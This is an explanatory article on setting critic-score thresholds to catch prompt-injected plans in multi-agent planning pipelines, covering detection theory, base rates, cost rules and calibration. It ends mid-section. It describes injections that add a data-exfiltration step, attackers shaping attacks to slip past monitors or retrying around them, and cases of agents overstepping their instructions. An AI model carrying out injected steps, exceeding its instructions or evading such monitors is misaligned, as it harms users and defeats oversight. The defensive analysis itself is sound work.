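# Critic-score thresholds as a defence in multi-agent planning pipelines: blocked attacks and false alarms

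## How a planning pipeline uses a critic's score to stop a plan

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database or an email account, so it can carry out requests as well as answer them. In a planning pipeline, a planner agent breaks the user's goal into steps, an executor agent carries them out, and a critic agent judges the plan or its results. If the critic gives a numerical score, a developer can set a fixed threshold and flag any plan whose score crosses it. The flag may stop the plan. Developers use this rule to defend against attackers who try to take over the plan, but it also flags some harmless plans.

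### From the request to the plan

An employee might ask for a report comparing the company's third-quarter finances with the second quarter's, to be emailed to the finance director. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats financial reporting as a natural case for separating planning from execution, since the work needs accuracy and an audit trail. The planner might return five steps: fetch the figures, check them against the ledger, compute the changes, write the report, and email it to the director. The executor carries out the steps one at a time. It can be a smaller and cheaper model than the planner, or even ordinary code, because the plan already specifies what to do.

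An agent's backbone is the language model it runs on. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026), a study of attacks on planners, reports that most current pipelines use one backbone for all three agents because that is cheap and simple. With a shared backbone, text that misleads the planner may mislead the critic in the same way.

The defence exists mainly because such texts can carry prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says the primary new threat to browsers that act on a user's behalf is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from outside content and not from the user. In the finance example, the planner might consult a document on reporting rules before writing the plan. If an attacker has tampered with that document,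 the plan may have a different aim or an extra recipient.

The executor treats each step as an instruction, so it carries out every step affected by a fault in the plan. Wang measures the effect of a fault as the share of steps that differ from the clean plan. In a five-step plan, an injection into one tool call changes at most one step, while an injection into the planner's material can change all five. This measure slightly understates the effect of the tool-call injection because it counts changes to the written steps, not to the data passed between them. For example, a false revenue figure fetched in step one would still reach the director's inbox, even if the later steps were unchanged.

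Separating planning from execution gives some protection. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that if the planner finishes before the pipeline reads anything from outside, planted text can corrupt the data but cannot add a step or call a new tool. That protection does not hold when the planner reads retrieved documents first, as in Wang's experiments, or when it plans again after seeing the executor's results. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PEAR*, a benchmark for planner-executor systems, that injections at the planner's stage succeeded more often than those at the executor's. Their attacker could write directly into the messages between the agents or into an agent's standing instructions, which takes much more access than planting a document.

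### The threshold rule

Let *d* be a deviation score, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the plan departs from the user's goal, where high is bad. With threshold *t*, the rule is:

flag the plan if *d* ≥ *t*.

Some critics give an alignment score *a* instead, where high is good. The inequality then turns round:

flag the plan if *a* < *t*.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4, a value Wang used in one experiment. If the critic gives the five-step finance plan a deviation score of 0.1, the plan runs. If the plan had a sixth step that sent a copy of the accounts to an unknown address, and the critic gave the plan 0.7, the rule would flag it.

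Raising the threshold can make a critic intervene more or less often, depending on whether a high score is good or bad. In *LLM-Cave* (2025), a test environment for decision-making, the critic gives each action the planner proposes a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a high score is good. Actions that score above 0.7 go ahead, and the critic replaces those below 0.7 with its own alternatives. Raising this threshold makes the critic intervene more often, but it would have the opposite effect with a deviation score, where a high score is bad.

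The pipeline also needs a rule for plans that score exactly at the threshold. Wang flags a plan only when its distance from a reference plan exceeds the threshold, so a tied plan passes, whereas the rule above would flag it. The difference hardly matters when scores are finely graded, but if the critic scores in tenths, a fair number of plans could score exactly 0.4.

A deviation score is a position on the critic's own scale, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that the plan is under attack. A developer has to measure scores on plans already known to be attacked or harmless to learn how many of each fall on either side of 0.4.

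A threshold defence needs a score before the plan runs, or at least before the first step that can't be undone. The critic in Wang's pipeline returns its verdict and deviation score only after it receives the goal, the plan and the output of every step, when the email has already been sent. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a verifier that inspects the plan before the executor begins.

### What the critic compares

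The most direct comparison is between the plan and the user's goal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, a system for teams of agents that reuse each other's procedures, score the gap between an agent's current goal and its assigned one as

*D*<sub>goal</sub> = β(1 − similarity) + (1 − β)(1 − consistency).

Similarity compares the wording of the two goals. Consistency is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of whether the intended operation fits the assignment, and β sets the weight between the two terms. Consistency is included because similar wording can describe different operations, such as finding a restaurant and booking one. Microsoft's *Task adherence*, a commercial check on planned tool calls, targets the same kind of mismatch. In one of its examples, a customer asks how much data they have used this month and the assistant prepares to change their data plan. The check returns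 a yes or no with a reason, so developers can't adjust any threshold inside it.

Anything a critic reads to compare a plan with its goal can carry an injection. Parker describes a critic for Chrome that sees only metadata about each proposed action and none of the untrusted page content. The critic therefore has less context for its judgement, but a malicious page cannot inject instructions into it directly.

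Other systems compare the plan with a reference plan. Liu and colleagues count the steps whose actions differ, add the dependencies between steps that appear in only one of the two plans, and divide by the combined number of steps and dependencies. Suppose the reference is the five-step finance plan, a simple chain with four dependencies, and the other plan adds the step that sends the accounts to an unknown address. If an unmatched step counts as a difference, the score is (1 + 1) / (6 + 5), or about 0.18. Wang divides the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one plan into the other, by the length of the longer plan, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17. Both scores are well below 0.4, although the added step is what makes the plan harmful. A sound plan that produces the same report using different steps could score higher than either.

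The source of the reference plan also matters. Liu and colleagues compare an agent's plan with the one its manager assigned, which detects an agent that has departed from its assignment but would detect nothing if the manager's plan were corrupt. Wang instead uses a reference plan that a planner on a different backbone writes for the same goal, without the injected material.

Finally, a critic can score results. In *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, a critic judges whether a candidate answer is sufficient for the user's question, and the planner uses that judgement to skip unnecessary steps and stop early. Judging results complements judging plans because, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) observes, a planner-executor system can depart from a good plan or faithfully carry out a bad one. A score for adherence to the plan catches only the departure.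 Under the grading instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an agent that follows a flawed plan perfectly should score high for adherence, and so would an executor that follows a corrupted finance plan exactly.

### What follows a flag

A flag records a suspicion, and stopping execution is a separate decision. Microsoft's advice leaves that decision to developers, who can block the call, log the event or require approval.

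A log entry alone does not affect the run, though it helps an investigator afterwards. Logging alone was the default in all five agent frameworks that *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested.

Revision lets the task continue. Chrome's critic vetoes an action and sends feedback to the planner, which writes a new plan. In Liu and colleagues' system, a score above the threshold prompts the manager to resolve the conflict and send the correction to the affected agents. A halt ends the run or pauses it until something else happens. Halting is the safest response to a real attack, but it is also the most disruptive response to a false alarm.

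The remaining option is to ask a person. Del Rosario and colleagues would require human approval for any critical or irreversible action, such as a payment, whether or not a critic has objected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, on the automatic checks in the company's coding agent, describes asking the user as a fallback. The agent may try another route after a block, but the system turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

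People are not dependable reviewers of such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline suggests that each false alarm makes a reviewer more likely to approve the next dangerous request. People may review plans more carefully than single commands. In ordinary use, according to the same report, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests.

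Developers can limit how many plans need human review by setting two thresholds, *t*₁ and a higher *t*₂, on a deviation score *d*. The plan runs if *d* < *t*₁, goes to a reviewer if *t*₁ ≤ *d* < *t*₂, and stops if *d* ≥ *t*₂. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, a finance plan that adds an unrequested comparison with a competitor might score 0.45 and go to review. This is a minor deviation that a person can quickly approve or reject.

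The reviewer in the middle band can also be a slower model. Anthropic runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then has a model reason at length about whatever the filter flagged. This resembles a middle band with no upper line, since an action stays blocked only if the second check agrees. On 10,000 actions from employees' real use, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small, but an increase is expected because a second check that can only release plans will release some bad ones.

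### The four outcomes and their rates

A plan is either attacked or harmless, and the critic either flags it or does not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked plan | Caught attack | Missed attack |
| Harmless plan | False alarm | Harmless plan passed |

The detection rate is the share of attacked plans that the critic flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacked plans that it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless plans that it flags.

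Suppose a company runs 1,000 plans, of which 20 are attacked. The critic flags 18 of the attacked plans, a detection rate of 90%, and 49 of the 980 harmless plans, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only 18 of the 67 flagged plans, or 27%, are attacked. This percentage is the precision of the flags, and it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the critic.

A false-alarm rate per action can't be compared directly with a rate per session. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 checked actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

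Attack success rate is harder to define. In principle, it is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. It differs from the miss rate because a caught attack still succeeds if the flag is only logged, and a missed one may fail because the executor lacks the right tool. Dong and colleagues write a check for each attack that tests whether the harmful outcome occurred, such as a leak of private data. Wang counts an attack as successful when the pipeline's own critic labels the result drifted or unsafe. An attack that the critic misses therefore counts as unsuccessful, which makes the number closer to a detection rate than to a measure of harm.

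For the user with an honest request, the figure that matters is benign task completion, the share of harmless tasks finished correctly with the defence switched on. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, *c* the completion rate among harmless plans that pass, and *r* the share of falsely flagged tasks that a retry or a reviewer brings to a correct finish. Then

benign task completion = (1 − *f*)*c* + *fr*.

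With *f* = 5% and *c* = 90%, completion is 85.5% if every flag halts the run for good (*r* = 0). If retries and reviewers rescue 80% of the flagged tasks, completion rises to 89.5% with the same critic, threshold and false-alarm rate. In a rescued run, the finance report arrives late, perhaps after the planner has reworded a step or the employee has confirmed the recipient. Anthropic relies on this kind of recovery in its coding agent, where a false alarm usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session.

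Retries also help attackers. If a critic misses 10% of attacked plans and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting at least one plan through in three attempts. A cap on consecutive blocks, like Anthropic's limit of three, keeps that chance from growing with further attempts.

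## Theory: what moving the threshold gains and loses

A developer can change a critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate by moving the threshold, without changing the critic. The two rates rise and fall together, because a threshold that catches more attacks also flags more harmless plans. Detection theory describes this trade-off for any score with a cut-off. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War to distinguish enemy objects from background noise, and security researchers later applied it to computer intrusions. In the examples below, a high score is bad and every flag halts the run.

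### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a developer collects deviation scores for thousands of harmless plans and thousands of attacked ones, and draws a histogram of each. Most harmless plans score low, but a plan for an unusual request can score high. Most attacked plans score high, but some, like the finance plan with one added step, score low. The histograms overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some plans.

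In this worked example, harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and attacked scores follow N(2.5,1). These scores can fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1, but squeezing the scale to fit that range and moving the threshold with it would not change which plans the rule flags. The two distributions and all figures calculated from them are illustrative.

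With threshold *t*,

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − 2.5),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of an N(0,1) distribution that lies below *x*. A false-alarm rate of 2% needs a threshold of 2.05. That is a little below the average attacked score, so the critic detects about 67% of attacks. To cut false alarms to 0.1%, the developer has to raise the threshold to 3.09, and detection drops to about 28%. The critic now raises a twentieth of the false alarms and misses more than half of the attacks it used to catch.

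Improving both rates at once requires a score that puts more distance between the two groups. In the last column below, attacked scores follow N(3.5,1) and harmless scores are unchanged.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection, attacked mean 2.5 | Detection, attacked mean 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 89% | 99% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 97% |
| 2.05 | 2% | 67% | 93% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 28% | 66% |

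More information can produce that distance if the critic can use it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of runtime checks on agents that use tools, Ray (2026) built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instruction text, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance on such pairs. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for a model with half a billion parameters.

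### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the critic flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A critic that flags plans at random gives a straight line between those points. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve, while a better score gives a higher curve.

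Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that a developer can reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds' points on the curve by choosing between the thresholds at random. If a rule's curve dips below such a line, the rule can therefore be improved.

Flagging the plans with the largest likelihood ratios gives the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). The likelihood ratio is how much more common a score is among attacked plans than among harmless ones. For the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is exp(2.5*x* − 3.125), which rises with *x*, so a single threshold is the best rule. If the attacked scores were more spread out than the harmless ones, very low scores would also point to an attack, and a single threshold would miss those attacks.

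Ray applies the lemma to agents and concludes that no rule or combination of rules working from the same information can beat this limit. A second filter that only reprocesses the critic's score therefore doesn't help. In a two-threshold scheme, a human who reviews the cases scoring between the thresholds can help only by knowing or noticing something the critic did not.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked plan scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC in the example is 0.96. That is higher than the 0.66 to 0.86 Ray found when 23 judge models scored 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. If the best judge's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, the attacked mean would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless one, and a threshold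 with a 2% false-alarm rate would detect roughly 30% of attacks. A critic that sees a whole plan might do better, because it has more information than a judge reading one instruction.

The AUC also includes performance at false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, recommends reporting detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate. Ray suggests stating a target for both errors, such as missing at most 5% of attacks while blocking at most 10% of harmless actions. The example critic fails that target despite its AUC of 0.96, because it misses 11% of attacks when it blocks 10% of harmless actions.

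Real scores need not form bell curves. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested classifiers that screen text for prompt injection before a model reads it. One classifier was given 1,472 harmless prompts that resembled attacks or discussed security. It scored 62.8% of them at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the verdict on at most about one prompt in twenty.

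Shire and Kim then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on three classifiers they had trained. They wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on prompts from public collections. F1 combines the detection rate with the precision of the flags. No threshold met both conditions. The lowest false-alarm rate any of the three classifiers reached at the required F1 was about 23% on average. Shire and Kim had chosen the prompts to provoke false alarms, so ordinary traffic would trigger fewer. But the classifiers made these errors with high confidence, so no threshold could remove them without losing most of the detections.

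### Many checks in one run

A pipeline may ask its critic for a score at every step or every tool call. If each check has false-alarm rate *α* and the checks are independent, the chance that a harmless run of *n* checks meets at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Over 20 checks, a false-alarm rate of 2% per check interrupts about 33% of harmless runs, and a rate of 0.1% interrupts about 2%. So a developer who wants to interrupt only 2% of harmless runs has to use the stricter threshold, where the example critic detects 28% of attacks at each check.

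The chance of detecting an attack can also grow with the number of steps it alters. If an attack alters five steps, the critic has five chances to catch it instead of one, and if those chances are independent, it flags at least one of the steps about 80% of the time. The first harmful steps may already have run by the time the critic flags one.

Checks within a run are rarely independent, because the same critic is reading the same task. At a 2% false-alarm rate over 20 checks, harmless runs average 0.4 false alarms each with or without correlation, but correlation changes how those alarms are spread across runs. The share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm can range from 2%, if all 20 checks always give the same verdict, to 40%, if no run has more than one false alarm.

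Suppose that one harmless task in ten is of a kind the critic tends to flag, such as sending accounts to an outside auditor. The critic flags 20% of the checks on those tasks and none on the rest, so the average is again 2%. About 10% of all harmless runs are now interrupted, compared with 33% under independence, but those are nearly all the runs of the flagged kind. Retrying is unlikely to help, since the next attempt can be flagged for the same reason, so an employee who deals with the auditor can hardly use the system.

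The same reasoning applies when several critics check one plan and the pipeline halts if any of them flags it. Ray gives limits that hold however the critics' errors are related. If two critics each have a 2% false-alarm rate and miss 33% of attacks, together they flag between 2% and 4% of harmless plans, and both miss between 0% and 33% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 11% of attacks. Critics that share a backbone probably tend to miss the same attacks, which would make the pair little better than one critic.

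*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows that step-by-step checking can produce many false alarms. In one condition, models monitored reasoning traces for errors and gave a verdict at every step, and a single objection counted against the whole trace. The weakest monitor cleared 17.8% of the sound traces, and the strongest cleared 96.7%. On average, the monitors also missed more errors this way than when they read the complete trace (42% against 38%). They could not see later steps while judging earlier ones, so the repeated verdicts only partly explain these results.

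### Rare attacks

The precision of the flags falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detection rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Let *π* be the share of plans that are attacked, *D* the detection rate and *α* the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives

share of flags that are real attacks = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

If a critic with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate screens 100,000 plans, 100 of which are attacked, it flags 90 of the attacked plans and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 4% of the flags are real attacks. For half of the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

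When attacks are rare, most flags from a critic with 90% detection and 2% false alarms can be wrong. People tend to expect most of them to be right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated the effect for a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 100,000, 66% would be real, or 58% if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and expected that staff would soon ignore an alarm that was usually wrong.

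A 2% false-alarm rate is low by present standards. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested checks on the plans of robots that act on spoken or written instructions, and two model-based guardrails flagged 18% and 27% of harmless plans. If one plan in 1,000 were an attack and a guardrail detected 90% of attacks, an 18% false-alarm rate would mean that about one flag in 200 was a real attack.

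Test sets understate the share of flags that would be false alarms in real use, because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. One detector they trained had an AUC of 0.88. At the threshold they had fixed in advance, 7.6% of its flags would be real attacks if 2% of sessions were attacked, and 0.4% would be if one session in 1,000 were.

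The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were raised on safe runs. If unsafe runs were rarer than in that sample, a larger share of the alarms would be false, even if the monitors' error rates stayed the same.

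An unflagged plan is very likely to be harmless. In the example with 100,000 plans, only 10 of the 97,912 unflagged plans are attacked. This is mostly because attacks are rare. Even before the critic scores them, 999 in every 1,000 plans are harmless.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Even if only 4% of flags are real attacks, halting on every flag may be reasonable, depending on how the harm from a missed attack compares with the harm from a false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

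Let *p* be the probability that a plan is attacked, given everything known about it. Let C<sub>false</sub> be the cost of halting a harmless plan and C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of letting an attacked one run, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Halting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C<sub>false</sub>, and letting the plan run has an expected cost of *p*C<sub>miss</sub>. Halting is cheaper when

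(1 − *p*)C<sub>false</sub> < *p*C<sub>miss</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

If a needless halt costs $20 of an employee's time and a missed attack costs $5,000, the developer should halt any plan whose probability of attack is above 0.4%. In the example with 2,088 flags, halting every flagged plan wastes about $40,000 on harmless plans and prevents $450,000 of losses, although 96% of the halts are mistakes. If a missed attack costs only $200, the developer should halt only plans whose probability of attack is above 9%. Halting every flagged plan would still waste about $40,000 but prevent only $18,000 of losses.

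*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and makes the same point with credit cards. A bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount. The right probability threshold therefore depends on the size of the payment. By the same reasoning, a plan that reads a file and a plan that transfers money should have different thresholds.

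Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Halting an attacked plan still has a cost, because it delays the employee's report. The formula remains correct if C<sub>miss</sub> counts only the loss beyond what the halt would have cost. If the delay costs $20 whether or not the plan was attacked, and the attack would cause a $5,000 loss, C<sub>miss</sub> is $4,980.

### From a score to a probability

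The rule needs a probability, and a raw critic score is not one. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 would turn 0.9 into 0.81 but leave the order of the plans and the ROC curve unchanged, so a critic can rank plans well even when its scores can't be read as probabilities. Elkan describes this problem in a common family of classifiers whose estimates are usually too close to 0 or 1, although their ranking tends to be right. In such cases he advises finding the working threshold by experiment, and the next section covers calibration methods for doing this.

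Even a score that was a correct probability on the test set overstates the probability of an attack when attacks are rarer in use. Suppose half of the test plans were attacked, and 90% of the plans that scored 0.9 were attacks, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a pipeline where one plan in 1,000 is attacked, the odds at the same score fall to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

When the two distributions are known, the likelihood ratio connects the score to the cost rule. The odds that a plan is attacked are its likelihood ratio multiplied by *π*/(1 − *π*), so the developer should halt when

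likelihood ratio > (C<sub>false</sub> / C<sub>miss</sub>) × (1 − *π*) / *π*.

For the bell curves N(0,1) and N(2.5,1), with costs of $20 and $5,000, the best threshold moves a long way as attacks become rarer:

| Attacked plans | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.60 | 27% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 76% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 | 0.01% | 13% |

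The critic is the same in every row. A developer who copies a threshold from a published experiment also adopts its assumptions about how harmful missed attacks are relative to false alarms and how often attacks occur, usually without knowing what those assumptions are.

The precision of the flags can't replace this calculation, because precision averages over all flagged plans, while the decision to move the threshold slightly depends on the plans that score close to it. At a threshold of 2.05, with one plan in 1,000 attacked, about 3% of flagged plans are attacked, but only 0.7% of the plans that score exactly 2.05 are.

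### What the theory assumes

All these results assume that the two distributions are fixed. If harmless work changes, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold changes too. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot-control models, one monitor's threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms but gave 26.5%. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on four kinds of agent work and tested it on a fifth, in which all the tools were new. They held out each of the five kinds in turn, and the false-alarm rate was between 50% and 72%, compared with 12% to 32% when the detector had seen the same kind of work in training.

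Blocking an agent can also change what it does next. Ray constructs two systems with the same ROC curve and the same behaviour when nothing is blocked. After a block, one ends safely and the other proposes a new harmful action, so the same critic protects them to different degrees. Ray also reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that blocked suspicious calls. With one judge model, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With another, the numbers were 29 and 22. Scores from uninterrupted runs would not have revealed the attacks that succeeded only with the gate.

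The theory also assumes that the attacker does not influence the score. An attacker who learns to write attacks that look ordinary can move the attacked distribution closer to the harmless one. If its mean fell from 2.5 to 1 in the example, a threshold of 2.05 would detect about 15% of attacks instead of 67%. The false-alarm rate would stay at 2%, so the developer could not detect the change from that rate.

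## Calibration studies: ways to set the threshold

The theory assumes that the developer knows how the scores of harmless and attacked plans are distributed. In practice, a developer has only a sample of scores, often from harmless plans alone, because real attacks are rare and hard to collect. Calibration uses such a sample to set a threshold that meets a stated error target. The methods differ in the data they need and the error they limit. As before, a high score is bad.

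| Method | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Value chosen by hand | None | None |
| Mean of harmless scores plus *k* standard deviations | Harmless scores | A false-alarm rate, if the shape of the distribution is known |
| Quantile of harmless scores | At least 1/*α* − 1 harmless scores | False-alarm rate of at most *α*, on average |
| Bound on unsafe runs | Scores of attacked actions or runs | Share of unsafe runs of at most *δ*, on average |
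| Rule that uses the run's history | The probability of each event after a block or a pass | Lowest cost for a given risk, if those probabilities are right |

### A value chosen by hand

Wang sets both thresholds in *PlanFlip* at 0.4 without describing any calibration, and the prompt-injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* default to 0.5. Such values may work well, but their error rates are unknown until someone measures them, and can change even with the length of a text.

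*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into short windows and flags the document if any window reaches the threshold. The detector ranked documents almost perfectly at every length, with an AUC of at least 0.9978. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its false-alarm rate rose with length, because longer documents have more windows that can trigger a false alarm. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows. If these were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would give a rate of about 98% for the document, by the earlier formula.

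Developers with a set of labelled attacks can instead try many thresholds and keep the best. Shire and Kim tried thresholds in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on a validation set. This is better than guessing, but choosing the highest F1 does not set a limit on the rate of missed attacks or the rate of false alarms.

### The mean plus *k* standard deviations

If *m* is the mean of the harmless scores and *s* their standard deviation, the *k*-sigma rule sets

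*t* = *m* + *ks*.

Suppose a developer runs 19 harmless finance-report requests and the critic gives the plans these deviation scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.22, 0.31, 0.46.

The harmless scores have a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.107, so a threshold *k* = 3 standard deviations above the mean is 0.45. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this threshold would flag about 0.13% of harmless plans. Deviation scores are rarely close to normal, however, because most harmless plans score near 0 and a few score much higher. Without assuming any distribution, Cantelli's inequality shows only that the rate is at most 1/(1 + *k*²), or 10% for *k* = 3, and even this bound requires the true mean and standard deviation.

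Those few high scores also raise the threshold. Without the plan that scored 0.46, the threshold would be 0.33. A more robust version replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

*t* = median + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD.

The factor 1.4826 makes the second term equal to *k* standard deviations when scores are normal. In the example, the median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.32. Removing the highest score lowers it only to 0.27. The robust version works poorly when a critic gives most harmless plans a score of exactly 0, because the median, the MAD and therefore the threshold are then all 0.

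*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robust version to protect groups of agents that exchange messages. The system scores communication states rather than plans, and it doesn't use a critic's verdict. It represents each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages as a list of numbers, and adds the incoming message to the recipient's list. A neural network then estimates how the message would affect the other agents as they communicate. A second network, trained only on harmless traces, reconstructs the resulting states, and the score is the squared reconstruction error. The system flags a message if the error for any agent or for the group exceeds its threshold.

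Shi and colleagues chose *k* = 3 because of the common three-sigma convention, not to meet a false-alarm target. They tried values from 1 to 6 and found detection most stable between 2 and 4. Smaller values caused too many false alarms, and larger values led to more missed attacks. Replacing the robust threshold with one that assumes a normal distribution lowered F1 only slightly on one type of attack, from 98.68% to 97.87%.

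With eight agents, and averaged over four types of attack and four communication layouts, the results were:

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy under attack | 63.78% | 89.83% |
| Attack success rate | 34.62% | 5.37% |

For most tasks, the group counted as accurate if at least half of its agents gave the right answer. An attack counted as successful if it corrupted the answer or, in the tool attacks, made another agent follow the attacker's instruction. Most of the gain in accuracy was under tool attacks and poisoned memory, while accuracy under prompt injection rose only from 85% to 88%. Part of the gain probably comes from the response to a flag, because the system replaces a detected malicious prompt with a harmless one and asks for tampered messages to be resent.

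Both figures come from runs under attack, so neither measures benign task completion. Shi and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless runs. On one type of attack, 98.4% of the flagged messages were malicious, and the system caught 99.0% of malicious messages. If half of all messages had been malicious, those figures would imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%, well above the 0.13% expected from a three-sigma threshold. The developers also calculated the thresholds from the training traces. A network usually reconstructs familiar traces better than new ones, so these thresholds may be too low for new harmless messages.

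### A quantile of harmless scores

The quantile rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The developer sorts *n* harmless scores from lowest to highest, chooses a target false-alarm rate *α*, and calculates

*r* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

The threshold *t* is the *r*-th lowest score, and the rule flags a new plan if *d* > *t*. For the 19 scores above and a target of 10%, *r* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th lowest score is 0.31, so the threshold is 0.31. For a target of 5%, *r* is 19 and the threshold is 0.46. For 1%, *r* rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the rule can't flag anything.

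The guarantee holds because a new harmless plan from the same source as the 19 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking of scores. Its score exceeds the 18th lowest old score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2/20, or 10%, probability. Ties can only lower that probability. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration. It requires exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the old and new plans is equally likely.

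In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of monitors that warn when an agent is about to fail, a rounding error made some scores that should have tied with the threshold count as above it. This inflated both false alarms and detections until the researchers corrected the error.

Keeping the expected false-alarm rate within 1% requires at least 99 harmless plans for calibration, and keeping it within 0.1% requires at least 999. *PVDetector* (2026), a prompt-injection detector for agents with a narrow purpose, uses 100 harmless queries to set its threshold for at most 1% false alarms. If the threshold flags one of those 100 queries, the expected rate on new queries is 2/101, or about 2%. To keep the expected rate within 1%, the threshold must be the highest of the 100 scores.

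The guarantee is also an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. One developer with an unlucky sample can do much worse. With 19 scores and a 10% target, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting threshold flags more than 20% of harmless plans. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a version that holds with a stated confidence. If the threshold is set so that a share *q* of *n* harmless scores lies above it, then with probability at least 1 − *ε*,

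false-alarm rate ≤ *q* + √(ln(2/*ε*) / 2*n*).

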